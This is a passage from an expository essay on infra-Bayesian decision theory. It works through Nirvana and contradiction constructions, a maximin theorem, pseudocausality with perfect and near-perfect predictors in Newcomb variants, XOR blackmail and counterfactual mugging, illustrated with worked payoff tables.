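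Only the part of the mass that leads to a contradiction disappears. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent plays, and the agent gets nothing if it doesn't play, which counts as a loss of 1. If the agent one-boxes when it plays but the forecast is two-boxing, the half of the mass in which it plays disappears. The half in which it doesn't play remains, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Infinite Nirvana would have made this entire environment infinitely good.

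If the reward is 1 minus the loss, a contribution with total mass λ has the same value as an a-measure with scale λ and constant 1 − λ. A contradiction therefore counts as the maximum reward of 1. This makes Gelb's construction a version of Nirvana with a finite reward, but it doesn't require inventing an outcome in which the agent receives that reward. Appel later wrote that the Nirvana trick had at first looked like a strange hack but emerged by itself once the mathematics was in its most elegant form.

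### The maximin theorem

Nirvana represents one predictor of known accuracy. Appel and Kosoy (2020) also prove a theorem about sets of predictors. They define a policy-dependent environment as a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the agent's policy, the history so far and the latest action. Let S be a set of such environments. The theorem is that S can always be translated into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis Θ such that, for every utility function U,

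the policies π that maximize the lower expectation of U under Θ(π)

are exactly

the policies π that maximize inf over e in S of E(U when π meets e).

An agent with this hypothesis therefore chooses the policy whose worst expected utility over S is highest. If S has only one member, the agent behaves like one that follows updateless decision theory.

For each policy, the agent collects the distributions over histories that the members of S would produce. It then adds their mixtures and limits. This cannot lower the worst case, because a mixture is never worse than its worst component. Normalizing shifts every policy's value by the same amount and multiplies it by the same positive factor, so the best policies stay the same.

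The theorem's one substantive condition is that changes to the agent's policy in the very distant future must have little effect on what happens now, and the same limit on this effect must hold for every member of S. A finite S meets the condition if each of its members does. The condition allows a predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will one-box in the next 100 rounds. It rules out a predictor that requires one-boxing in every round forever, because a single change of plan in the remote future would empty today's box.

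The theorem does not require the predictor's forecasts to be correct. A noisy predictor is a policy-dependent environment whose probabilities reflect the noise, and an absent predictor is an environment whose probabilities do not depend on the policy. S can include both, along with predictors that penalize randomizing or reward greed. The next table shows how the choice of an agent that cannot randomize changes as S grows.

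| Members of S | Worst case of one-boxing | Worst case of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 10 | 1 | One box |
| The above and a predictor of accuracy 0.6 | 6 | 1 | One box |
| The above and a coin flip | 5 | 1 | One box |
| The above and an always-empty box | 0 | 1 | Both boxes |

These are the same worst-case choices worked out earlier with credal sets, because the theorem changes how the agent represents its beliefs but not which policy maximin favours. The agent in the last row can still avoid the fallback by moving the empty box into a separate hypothesis and weighting the two hypotheses.

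Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that solving decision problems this way is a kind of cheating, because it assumes the agent starts with the right hypothesis. Whether the agent could learn that hypothesis from repeated encounters is a separate question.

### What the agent can count on

Let v be the highest lower expectation that any policy achieves over S. If the true environment is in S, the agent's expected reward is at least v, and no other policy guarantees more over S. As before, the guarantee covers only expected reward and does not limit regret.

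The agent doesn't need an exact description of the true environment to have this guarantee. Suppose it believes only that, in a long series of boxes, each one is full with probability at least 0.5 whatever has happened before. If that is true, one-boxing averages at least 5 and two-boxing at least 6, no matter how complicated the rule for filling the boxes is. Kosoy describes infra-Bayesian agents as assuming that the world has some simple properties they can exploit, rather than that the whole world is simple.

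If the true environment is not in S, the theorem guarantees nothing. An agent that considers only a perfect predictor and one of accuracy 0.6 expects at least 6. It gets 0 if the box is always empty. It also gets 0 if the predictor fills the box only for agents that take both, when it could have had 11 by taking both. A Bayesian that takes one box without considering such a predictor has the same loss of 11.

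If the set is slightly wrong, the agent's expected reward can fall only a limited amount below the guaranteed value v. Payoffs lie between 0 and 11, so if the true distribution over outcomes under the agent's chosen policy is within a total variation distance d of some member's, the expected reward is at least v − 11d. For example, an agent that believes the predictor's accuracy is at least 0.6 counts on an expected reward of 6. If the accuracy is really 0.55, the distance is 0.05 and the bound is 5.45, and the agent's expected reward is 5.5.

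Nirvana and Gelb's contradictions both carry a risk of this kind, because they represent a perfect predictor by excluding errors altogether rather than making them very unlikely. If the predictor is really flipping a coin, the agent still takes one box, expecting 10. It earns 5 on average, and would have averaged 6 by taking both boxes. It also can't update if it takes one box and finds it empty. Its hypothesis gives that history no mass, so the update would divide by zero, as Bayes' rule would after an observation with probability zero. An agent can protect itself by including some noise in the model or by keeping another hypothesis in its prior.

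### Is it evidential decision theory in disguise?

One reader of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that, in Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent seems to be an evidential agent that gives no credence to a wrong forecast, and that Nirvana merely hides the credences. The author agreed that the two agents behave alike here. An evidential agent that is certain that the forecast is correct values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1, the same numbers that Nirvana produces.

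The author replied that the agents differ in problems where evidence arrives before the choice, such as counterfactual mugging, in which an agent must decide whether to pay after losing a coin toss. An evidential agent judges its acts by the probabilities it has after seeing the evidence, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent still counts the value of the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. An evidential agent must also calculate probabilities conditional on each act, and these are undefined for an act it is certain it will not take. An infra-Bayesian agent needs no probabilities for its own acts because it finds a minimum for each policy separately.

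The agents can also differ without any early evidence, as evidential and functional agents do in the smoking lesion. Suppose there is no predictor, but a hidden trait makes people likely to one-box, and whoever fills the box is more likely to do so for people with the trait. In the records, 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers found a full box. An evidential agent that goes by these records values one-boxing at 9 and two-boxing at 2, so it takes one box. An infra-Bayesian agent with the correct hypothesis, that its policy does not affect the contents, takes both boxes and gets 1 more than it would by one-boxing. A defender of evidential decision theory could reply that an agent aware of its own inclinations should take them into account, and would then take both boxes too.

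Aryal and colleagues make the stronger claim that their own agent one-boxes for the correct reason, while an evidential agent one-boxes without modelling the causal structure. But they built that reason into the model they gave the agent, so their experiment does not show that the agent could have found it.

These replies show that the agent is not evidential, but they would apply equally to a Bayesian that follows updateless decision theory. Another reader asked why one shouldn't simply use such a Bayesian. The main answer is realizability, since an infra-Bayesian agent can leave part of the world undescribed. Newcomb's problem in its standard form gives no reason to prefer one agent to the other, because the predictor is perfect and its rules are known, which leaves nothing undescribed.

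### Would best-case reasoning do as well?

Another early reader doubted that anything in the theory requires the worst case. Suppose the agent judges each policy by its best case instead, and a wrong forecast brings an infinite penalty in place of an infinite reward. One-boxing is then worth 10 or −∞ and two-boxing is worth −∞ or 1. The best cases are 10 and 1, so the agent takes one box as before. Kosoy agreed that this works. (Appel pointed out that the penalty must not go together with worst-case reasoning, since every policy would then be worth −∞ and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.)

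The Nirvana construction therefore gives no reason to prefer worst-case choice to best-case choice. Kosoy defends worst-case choice because it guarantees a minimum. If the truth is in the set, a worst-case agent receives, on average, at least the value it calculated, whereas a best-case agent knows only that its average will be no higher than the value it calculated.

The best-case and worst-case agents can choose differently when there may be no predictor. Suppose the set contains a perfect predictor and an always-empty box. The best-case agent takes one box because it could get 10, and the worst-case agent takes both because that guarantees 1. The best-case agent gets 10 if the predictor exists and 0 if the box is always empty, so the worst-case agent's guarantee does not mean it will earn more.

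With weighted hypotheses, the worst-case and best-case agents again agree about the boxes. In the earlier example, with a weight of 0.2 on the perfect predictor and unknown contents without one, the worst-case agent preferred one box to two but preferred a sure payment of 3 to either. The best-case agent assumes the box is full when there is no predictor, so it values one-boxing at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 and two-boxing at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 11 = 9. It also prefers one box, and like the worst-case agent it would switch to two if the weight fell below 0.1, but it would refuse the payment. If the weight is correct and the box is always empty without a predictor, the best-case agent would average 2 after expecting 10.

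The reader also doubted that risk aversion could justify the worst case, because cautious people do not usually reason that way. Kosoy and Appel answered that general sets of a-measures allow milder kinds of caution than credal sets do. In an example of Kosoy's, an agent has half a dollar and may bet any part of it at even odds on one of two outcomes. One a-measure puts a mass of 3 on the first outcome, and the other puts a mass of 1 on the second. If the agent bets x on the second outcome, its values under the two a-measures are 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x. The smaller of these is highest at x = 0.25, so the agent bets half its money. With a credal set, betting either everything or nothing would always be optimal. The reader still asked what fact about the world could make those masses the right ones. Kosoy answered that with a credal set, the agent is guaranteed a fixed minimum if the true distribution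 is in the set, while with a more general set, the guaranteed minimum varies with the true distribution.

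## Perfect and almost perfect predictors

An agent that believes its predictor is perfect assigns probability zero to an error. This can have quite different consequences from assigning a very small probability, even though a predictor that errs once in a thousand forecasts looks much like one that never errs.

### Is infallibility special?

The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* calls an infallible predictor the limit case and marks two of the four cells in the payoff table as impossible. The agent cannot take both boxes and find the opaque one full, or take only the opaque box and find it empty. The remaining payoffs are 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so one-boxing can look right even to someone who would take both boxes if the predictor sometimes erred.

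The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that it is irrational to let infallibility make this difference, where an infallible predictor is one that is certain to be actually correct. The numbers for the two boxes support this argument. For an agent that maximizes V, one-boxing is better by 20α − 11, which is 8.98 at an accuracy of 0.999 and 9 at an accuracy of 1. Raising the accuracy from 0.999 to 1 therefore adds 0.02, the same as raising it from 0.6 to 0.601. A causal agent takes both boxes at 0.999 because the contents are already fixed. They are also fixed at 1, so it has no reason to switch.

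The impossible cells don't refute the causal agent's argument. If the forecast is certain to be correct, nobody will take both boxes and find 11, but it doesn't follow that a one-boxer who had taken both would have found less. To block the argument, a defender of the limit case must also assume that the predictor would have forecast differently if the agent had chosen differently. The link between choice and forecast then justifies one-boxing, and a link that held 99.9% of the time would justify it nearly as well.

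Ahmed also attributes the intuition to a well-documented cognitive illusion. The bibliography of *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* includes Maurice Allais's 1953 paper on choice under risk, so the illusion is probably the certainty effect. People tend to value an increase in probability from almost certain to certain more than an equal increase elsewhere on the scale.

### When the agent can see both boxes

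Ahmed's argument fits the opaque box well, but in a variant with two transparent boxes, whether the predictor is perfect matters to some infra-Bayesian agents. The small box always holds 1. The large box holds 10 if the predictor forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full, and otherwise holds nothing. The agent sees the contents before choosing, so a policy has to specify one act for when the large box is empty and one for when it is full.

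An agent that would one-box on seeing a full box finds it full and gets 10. An agent that would take both boxes finds it empty, and gets 1 if it then takes both or 0 if it takes only the empty one. Causal and evidential agents do badly because, on seeing a full box, they would compare 10 with 11 and take both. A functional agent would one-box, so it gets 10.

Gelb again models a wrong forecast as a contradiction, so an act that departs from the forecast policy has a loss of 0. The table shows the losses for a perfect predictor, with an asterisk marking each contradiction. Winning 10 is a loss of 0, winning 1 is a loss of 0.9, and winning nothing is a loss of 1.

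| Agent's policy | Forecast: one-box if full | Forecast: one-box if empty, two-box if full | Forecast: always two-box | Worst loss | Loss if forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 0 | 1 | 0* | 1 | 0 |
| One-box if empty, two-box if full | 0* | 1 | 0* | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box if empty, one-box if full | 0 | 0* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Always two-box | 0* | 0* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

(The first forecast column covers two policies, which differ only in what they do with an empty box.)

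The infra-Bayesian agent minimizes the worst loss, so it takes both boxes when the large one is empty. It is indifferent about what to do when the large box is full, because the last two policies tie at 0.9. Against the real predictor, however, the first of these policies earns 10 and the second earns 1. Repeating the game doesn't break the tie, because with either policy the agent expects an empty box in every round and has low regret according to its model.

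The tie arises because Murphy, the imaginary adversary who picks the worst case, can choose a false forecast that the agent's actions never contradict. Suppose the agent would one-box if the large box were full and two-box if it were empty, and Murphy picks the forecast "always two-box". The large box is then empty, so the agent takes both boxes, as forecast. The forecast is wrong about what the agent would have done with a full box, but the agent never sees one.

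Graceful degradation fails here. The agent can lose 9 in every round even though it has exactly the right rule for the predictor and its error is zero.

### A transparent problem without the tie

Perfect prediction and transparent boxes are not enough to cause the trouble. In another version, the predictor leaves the large box empty exactly when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. Under this policy, the predictor fills the box and the agent collects 11.

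Here the infra-Bayesian agent finds the best policy, which is to one-box when the box is empty and two-box when it is full. If Murphy falsely predicts that the agent would two-box on an empty box, the box is empty, the agent one-boxes, and the contradiction removes all the mass. The worst case is therefore 11 for this policy, 10 for always one-boxing, and 1 for any policy that two-boxes on an empty box.

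Appel and Kosoy explain the difference by what the agent sacrifices. In this version, it is willing to make a bad situation worse, by leaving the 1 behind when the large box is empty, so that the situation never arises. If a false forecast brings the situation about anyway, the agent can prove the forecast wrong. In the earlier version, the agent has to make a good situation worse, by leaving the 1 behind when the large box is full, so that the situation can arise. A false forecast then keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could prove the forecast wrong.

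### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates these cases is pseudocausality. Let ν be the rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the agent's policy and the observations so far. For any policy π, define two sets of outcomes, where an outcome is a complete sequence of actions and observations:

- supp(νπ) contains the outcomes that have positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor forecasts π.
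- Cπ contains every outcome in which all the actions are ones that π would take, whatever the observations are.

The problem satisfies pseudocausality if there is an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

if supp(νπ) ⊆ Cπ*, then π is also optimal.

In other words, a policy that never visibly departs from π* must be as good as π*.

With a single opaque box the condition holds, because one-boxing is optimal and the only outcome of two-boxing contains an act that a one-boxer would not take. In the transparent version that depends on the full box, both optimal policies fail the condition. If π* is "two-box if empty, one-box if full", the counterexample is always two-boxing. It leads only to an empty box and two-boxing, which is what π* would do with an empty box, but it earns 1 instead of 10. If π* is "always one-box", the counterexample is "one-box if empty, two-box if full". It leads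 only to an empty box and one-boxing, which is again what π* would do, but it earns 0.

Gelb's theorem concerns an agent that meets the same problem over and over. Let a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 give round k a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, counting from k = 0, so that a γ near 1 represents a patient agent. Let M be the infra-Bayesian model of the repeated problem. If ν satisfies pseudocausality, then

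lim (γ → 1) | min over π of E_M(loss of π) − min over π of E_ν(loss of π) | = 0.

If a family of policies, one for each γ, becomes optimal for the model as γ approaches 1, it also becomes optimal for the real problem.

The proof first shows that the loss in the model is never lower than the real loss, because Murphy can always choose the correct forecast. For the upper bound, suppose the agent follows π* in every round. Pseudocausality implies that any false forecast that would raise the agent's loss above the optimum also has some chance of leading to a contradiction. Let c < 1 be the largest share of the mass that can survive such a forecast. After m harmful forecasts, at most cᵐ of the mass is left, so the total loss is at most cᵐ. The harm is also confined to m rounds, whose combined weight is at most 1 − γᵐ. Murphy can't make both bounds large, because increasing m raises the second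 but lowers the first.

For example, suppose the optimal loss is 0 and c is 0.9. The agent's loss is then at most about 0.16 when γ is 0.99, and at most about 0.005 when γ is 0.9999, whatever m Murphy picks.

The theorem shows that pseudocausality is sufficient for good behaviour in the long run. It does not guarantee good behaviour in a single round, although in the opaque problem the agent chooses correctly from the start, because a false forecast there leaves no mass.

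### A small chance of error

Now suppose that, with a small probability ε, the predictor mistakenly fills the box even when it forecasts that the agent would two-box on seeing it full. An agent that always two-boxes then occasionally sees a full box and takes both boxes, which an agent that one-boxes on a full box would not do. The problem therefore satisfies pseudocausality for any ε above zero.

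In a single round, the tie remains. Always two-boxing earns 11 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 10ε. The agent that would one-box on a full box has the same average in its worst case, where Murphy forecasts "always two-box". The agent then gets 1 with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it sees a full box and one-boxes, contradicting the forecast, and the model assigns this outcome the best possible payoff, 11.

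Repetition separates the policies. If Murphy makes the same false forecast in every one of n rounds, the chance that the agent never contradicts it is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01, this factor is about 0.37 at n = 100 and 0.0066 at n = 500. A single contradiction anywhere in a history removes all of that history's losses, so after 500 rounds the false forecasts would leave almost no loss.

Murphy does better by lying less often. If k of the n forecasts are false, the agent's average reward per round, with a contradiction counted as 11 in every round, is

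11 − (1 − ε)ᵏ × (1 + 9k/n).

The next table uses the k that is worst for the agent, with ε = 0.01.

| Rounds n | (1 − ε)ⁿ | Worst number of false forecasts | Worst case of one-boxing on a full box | Worst case of always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 88 | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 44 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0 | 10 | 1.1 |

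The agent takes both boxes whenever the large box is empty. When the large box is full, one-boxing is better from the second round on, and its worst-case payoff rises towards the 10 that the real predictor pays. With these payoffs, Murphy gains nothing from false forecasts once n reaches 9(1 − ε)/ε, which is 891 rounds for an error rate of 0.01.

Whether the agent believes its predictor is perfect or almost perfect can affect its choice, even though, for any fixed number of rounds, the values change smoothly as the error rate ε shrinks, much as Ahmed's argument suggests. With an error rate of one in a million and 100 rounds to play, one-boxing on a full box is better by only about 0.001 per round, but that is enough to settle the choice. At ε = 0 the options are tied, so the agent could earn 10 or 1 depending on how it breaks ties.

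An agent can therefore do better with a mistaken belief than with a correct one. If it plays many rounds against a perfect predictor and wrongly believes that the predictor errs one time in a hundred, it one-boxes on full boxes and gets 10 every time. With the correct belief, it may get 1. A Bayesian that selects its policy in advance doesn't have this problem. It compares 10 for one-boxing on a full box with 1 + 10ε for always two-boxing, and chooses correctly at any ε below 0.9, including ε = 0.

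### How much Nirvana is enough?

Gelb's contradictions act as a finite Nirvana, and whether a finite reward deters Murphy depends on how likely the agent is to receive it. When forecasts are true, the agent that one-boxes on a full box gets 10 a round. If the first forecast is false, the agent loses 9 with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it reaches Nirvana and gets 11 in every round, only 1 more than with true forecasts. The false forecast no longer lowers the agent's expected total when ε × n is at least 9(1 − ε), which again gives 891 rounds.

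The same comparison shows why a very improbable or very distant situation gives the agent little protection. Suppose the game never ends and each round counts 0.999 times as much as the one before. Nirvana starting now is then worth 1,000 more than winning 10 every round.

- If the false forecast has a 0.01 chance of immediate exposure, Murphy expects to give away 10 in order to take 8.91, and forecasts honestly.
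- If the chance of exposure is 0.001, Murphy gives away 1 to take 8.99, and lies.
- If the chance is 0.01 but exposure can come only after 1,000 rounds, discounting reduces the 10 to about 3.7, and Murphy lies again.

An infinite Nirvana reward removes these limits. Any positive chance of receiving it, however small or late, has infinite expected value, so Murphy never makes a forecast that the agent might disprove. The agent in the transparent problem then one-boxes on a full box in a single round, at any error rate above zero. But the break at zero is sharper. Under the false forecast "always two-box", this agent's value is infinite for every ε above 0, and 1 at ε = 0.

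Infinity also complicates updating, because a chance of Nirvana in the ruled-out histories would make an a-measure's constant infinite. Appel and Kosoy therefore discard such cases before updating. They consider the finite version more elegant, but used the infinite one in 2020 because it let them reproduce all the choices of updateless decision theory.

### Keeping the predictor perfect

An agent can handle the perfect transparent predictor without pretending that the predictor errs. The tie comes from building the predictor out of ordinary environments, each with a fixed forecast, and not from the worst-case rule. A belief function, which maps each policy directly to its possible results, can assign 10 to every policy that one-boxes on a full box. The maximin theorem in the previous section covers this case, and the agent then chooses as updateless decision theory prescribes. But the agent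 can no longer interpret its hypothesis as a set of ordinary environments it might be in.

Appel and Kosoy offer two ways to keep the environments. One is to let the agent explore, by having a random device occasionally make it do the opposite of what it intends. The predictor knows when this will happen and fills the box according to what the agent will actually do. Suppose the predictor falsely believes that the agent intends to two-box whatever it sees. When the device reverses the act, the predictor expects one-boxing and fills the box. The agent sees a full box and intends to one-box. This intention contradicts the predictor's belief, so the agent goes to Nirvana. Exploration gives the agent some chance of reaching the situation where it can expose the error.

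The other way is to allow infinitesimal probabilities. The agent gives a full box after a false forecast a probability greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, that is enough to deter Murphy. Appel and Kosoy prove that such hypotheses and belief functions without Nirvana can be translated into each other, so the choice between them is a matter of taste.

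An agent might know that the error rate ε is small without knowing whether it is zero. Credal sets have to contain their limits, and the result depends on when the agent adds them. If it adds the limit of the environments as ε goes to 0, it brings back the predictor whose false forecast nobody can disprove. If it first works out what each policy leads to and then adds the limit, it gets only the perfect predictor that forecasts correctly. Even then, the result violates pseudocausality, and translating it back into ordinary environments would bring back the predictor with the false forecast.

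### When a supposedly perfect predictor errs

Ahmed's argument is about which boxes to take. It doesn't cover what an agent should believe after seeing a wrong forecast, where the difference between certainty and near certainty matters under any theory.

Return to the opaque box. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.999 to a perfect predictor and 0.001 to one with an accuracy of 0.9. It takes one box and finds it empty. Under the perfect hypothesis, all the mass was on a full box. The update keeps none of that mass and moves the value of the full box, 10, into the constant. The hypothesis is now worth 10 whatever the agent does next, so the difference between its best and worst continuations is 0. Under the other hypothesis, a tenth of the mass survives. The agent multiplies each weight by the corresponding difference:

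- perfect predictor: 0.999 × 0 = 0
- accuracy of 0.9: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

After rescaling, the weights are 0 and 1. One error has removed a hypothesis that held 99.9% of the weight, just as it would for a Bayesian. Appel and Kosoy point out that their version of Bayes' rule conveniently drops any hypothesis that implies nothing the agent does from now on will matter, provided that at least one other hypothesis implies otherwise.

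Keeping the second hypothesis costs very little. It lowers the expected accuracy to 0.9999 and the value of one-boxing from 10 to 9.999.

If the agent's only hypothesis was that the predictor is perfect, an observed error leaves it with no hypothesis, and the update is undefined, just as P(A and B)/P(B) is for a Bayesian when P(B) is zero. Neither theory specifies what the agent should believe next or which boxes it should take in the following round. Its designer would have to supply a further rule, such as a reserve prior for use after an impossible observation. An agent whose only hypothesis was that the predictor has an accuracy of 0.999 would carry on as before.

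The infra-Bayesian update is more fragile than Bayes' rule in one respect: it can fail even when part of the hypothesis predicted the observation perfectly. Suppose a single hypothesis contains two unweighted possibilities. In one, the agent is always sent home with nothing. In the other, it always gets to play against a perfect predictor. The agent then observes that it is playing. The first possibility keeps no mass, and its constant is 0 because going home was worth nothing. Its value is therefore 0 whatever the agent does, and since no value can be lower, it is still the worst case. The difference between the best and worst continuations is then 0, so the update is undefined. A Bayesian that gave both possibilities some weight would conclude that it was playing.

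A refuted possibility is harmless if the agent would have received enough under it. Suppose a single hypothesis allows any accuracy from 0.9 to 1, and the agent one-boxes, finds the box empty, and has a further chance to win an amount f of up to 10. Perfect accuracy then has a constant of 10 and no mass, so its value is 10. An accuracy of 0.9 has a constant of 9 and a mass of 0.1, so its value is 9 + 0.1f, which is never above 10. The worst case is therefore an accuracy of 0.9, and the agent can still tell good continuations from bad ones. The agent that was sent home could get the same result by treating its two possibilities as separate hypotheses with their own weights, because the refuted one would then drop out.

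## Blackmail, counterfactual mugging and the cosmic ray problem

In the two-box problem, an agent loses 1 if it wrongly believes in a perfect predictor and 9 if it wrongly disbelieves in one. The same mistakes lead to different losses in other problems. Against one kind of blackmailer, an agent that refuses to pay loses nothing, however badly it misjudges the blackmailer's accuracy. Against another kind, an agent that overestimates the blackmailer's accuracy can lose nearly a thousand times as much as one that underestimates it. In the cosmic ray problem, the agent's mistaken belief is about its own action, and the belief makes itself true.

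### XOR blackmail

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the rumour is true. An honest blackmailer, who can predict her perfectly, finds out whether it is, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in just two cases:

- The house has no termites, and the blackmailer predicts that she will pay.
- The house has termites, and the blackmailer predicts that she will refuse.

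The letter explains these rules. XOR is the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying implies that the house has no termites and the loss is only $1,000, while refusing implies that it has them and the loss is $1,000,000. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. The agent's policy determines only whether the letter comes when there are termites or when there are none.

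| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Policy of refusing | No letter, loses nothing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2017) presents this as a problem where evidential decision theory fails, although it succeeds in several where causal decision theory fails. A causal agent refuses because its payment cannot affect the termites. A functional agent also refuses, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent thinks the letter and the termites would have been the same and it would have been $1,000 poorer, while the functional agent thinks the letter would never have come.

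An infra-Bayesian agent also refuses. Gelb measures losses in units of $1,000,000, so the average losses in the table become 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. Gelb's model also allows false forecasts, but counts the loss as zero when the agent's action contradicts the forecast. If the agent would pay but is forecast to refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites, and paying then contradicts the forecast. The loss is therefore zero, so the true forecast is the worst case for an agent that pays. If the agent would refuse but is forecast to pay, the letter comes only when there are no termites, and refusing then contradicts the forecast. There is still a 1% chance of termites without a letter, so the average loss is 0.01, the same as with a true forecast. The worst-case losses therefore equal the average losses in the table, and refusing has the smaller loss.

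In the termite story, the mistake of paying costs only $990 on average. It costs far more in the original version of the problem, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). There, an artificial agent trading on the stock market faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million. A policy of refusing loses $0.6 million on average, compared with $100.2 million for a policy of paying.

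### Why a refuser can be wrong about the blackmailer

Now suppose that the blackmailer's forecast is right only with probability α. The letter may then be false, since the blackmailer can misjudge what the homeowner will do. An agent that pays receives the letter with probability α if there are no termites and 1 − α if there are, so its average loss is

10,000 + 1,000 × (0.99α + 0.01(1 − α)) = 10,010 + 980α.

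An agent that refuses loses $10,000 on average, whatever the forecast's accuracy α. Paying costs an average of $10 more if the forecast is always wrong, $500 more if it is a coin flip, and $990 more if it is always right. Refusing is therefore always best, and an agent that refuses loses nothing by being wrong about α. Refusing is also best if there is no predictor and somebody sends the letter to everyone.

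An evidential agent's choice does depend on the accuracy, but in the wrong direction. At α = 0.99, an agent that has received the letter expects a 50% chance of termites if it refuses and about a 0.01% chance if it pays, so it pays. It refuses only if it believes α is below about 0.513. An evidential agent that wrongly believes the blackmailer is guessing therefore refuses, which saves it $990 on average.

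The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that self-knowledge might lead an evidential agent to choose correctly in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence fails in the blackmail problem. The letter links the termites to the payment itself, so the agent pays even if it knows its own inclinations perfectly. It refuses only if it gives paying a probability of zero, because it then cannot calculate the expected outcome of paying.

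A maximin agent can run into trouble here for another reason. Suppose it has no idea how likely termites are but knows that the blackmailer predicts perfectly. Its worst case is that the house certainly has termites. A payer then never receives the letter, and both policies lose exactly $1,000,000, so the agent has no reason to prefer refusing. This is the same kind of tie as the one between the two choices of boxes in the case of the hypothetical thief. Any upper limit below 1 on the probability of termites breaks the tie in favour of refusing.

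### Blackmail with a real threat

The blackmailer in XOR blackmail cannot hurt an agent who refuses to pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss one who can. She has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

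If her forecast is right with probability α, an agent that pays loses 1,000α on average, and one that refuses loses 1,000,000(1 − α).

| Accuracy α | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500 | $500,000 |
| 0.99 | $990 | $10,000 |
| 0.999 | $999 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 |

Refusing is better only when α is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. A functional agent that believes the blackmailer is perfect refuses even after receiving the demand, because it reasons that a policy of refusing would have prevented the demand. If the true accuracy is 0.99, the agent loses $9,010 more on average than it would by paying. If the blackmailer forecasts nothing and runs the program on everybody, the agent loses $1,000,000 when it could have paid $1,000. An agent that pays a perfect blackmailer loses only $1,000 more than it had to.

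Graceful degradation still holds because both losses are linear in α. The argument used for the two boxes shows that an agent that chooses by its mean estimate m has a regret of at most 1,001,000 × |α − m|. But an error of 0.01 in the estimate can now cost about $10,000, ten times the sum demanded, whereas the same error with the two boxes could cost at most 0.2, a fifth of what the transparent box holds.

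The threshold depends on the size of the threatened loss compared with the demand. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the blackmailer demands $100 million and threatens otherwise to release a computer virus that would cost the agent at least $150 million. At a loss of exactly $150 million, refusing is better once α is above 0.6, so an agent could be quite wrong about such a blackmailer and still be right to refuse.

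### Counterfactual mugging

In the version Gelb uses, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) set out the problem with heads and tails reversed, and specified that the agent will never see Omega again, so paying cannot earn the agent anything later.

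By the time Omega asks for money, the coin has landed heads and the agent can no longer win the $10,000. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, whatever they believe about Omega's accuracy. An agent that chooses its policy before the toss expects an average gain of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars from paying and nothing from refusing.

If Omega's forecast is right with probability α, the average gains are

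- paying: 0.5 × 10,000α − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000α − 50
- refusing: 0.5 × 10,000(1 − α) = 5,000 − 5,000α.

Paying is better when 10,000α exceeds 5,050, or α > 0.505. Newcomb's problem has the same threshold when the opaque box's prize is 100 times the transparent box's. The coin flip doesn't affect the threshold because it halves both the expected payment and the expected prize.

Suppose instead that the mugger is a fraud who asks for $100 on heads and never rewards anyone. A policy of paying then loses $50 on average, whereas refusing a perfect Omega forgoes an average of $4,950, or 99 times as much. An agent that is unsure which of the two it faces should therefore pay if it gives the perfect Omega a probability above 0.01. More generally, the break-even probability is the payment divided by the prize.

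A maximin agent that assigns no probabilities to the two muggers refuses to pay, because paying could lose 50 on average and refusing guarantees 0. This is the pessimistic fallback again. It is even harder to defend here than with the boxes, since the agent gives up a possible average gain of 4,950 to avoid a possible average loss of 50. If the agent were unsure only of Omega's accuracy, within a range of 0.5 to 1, it would pay, because paying would guarantee an average gain of at least 2,450.

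An infra-Bayesian agent that assigns weights to the two muggers as separate hypotheses pays when the weight on Omega is above 0.01. It keeps to this policy after seeing heads, because its update preserves the value of the tails branch as a constant. With a perfect Omega, paying is still worth 5,000 − 50 and refusing is worth 0.

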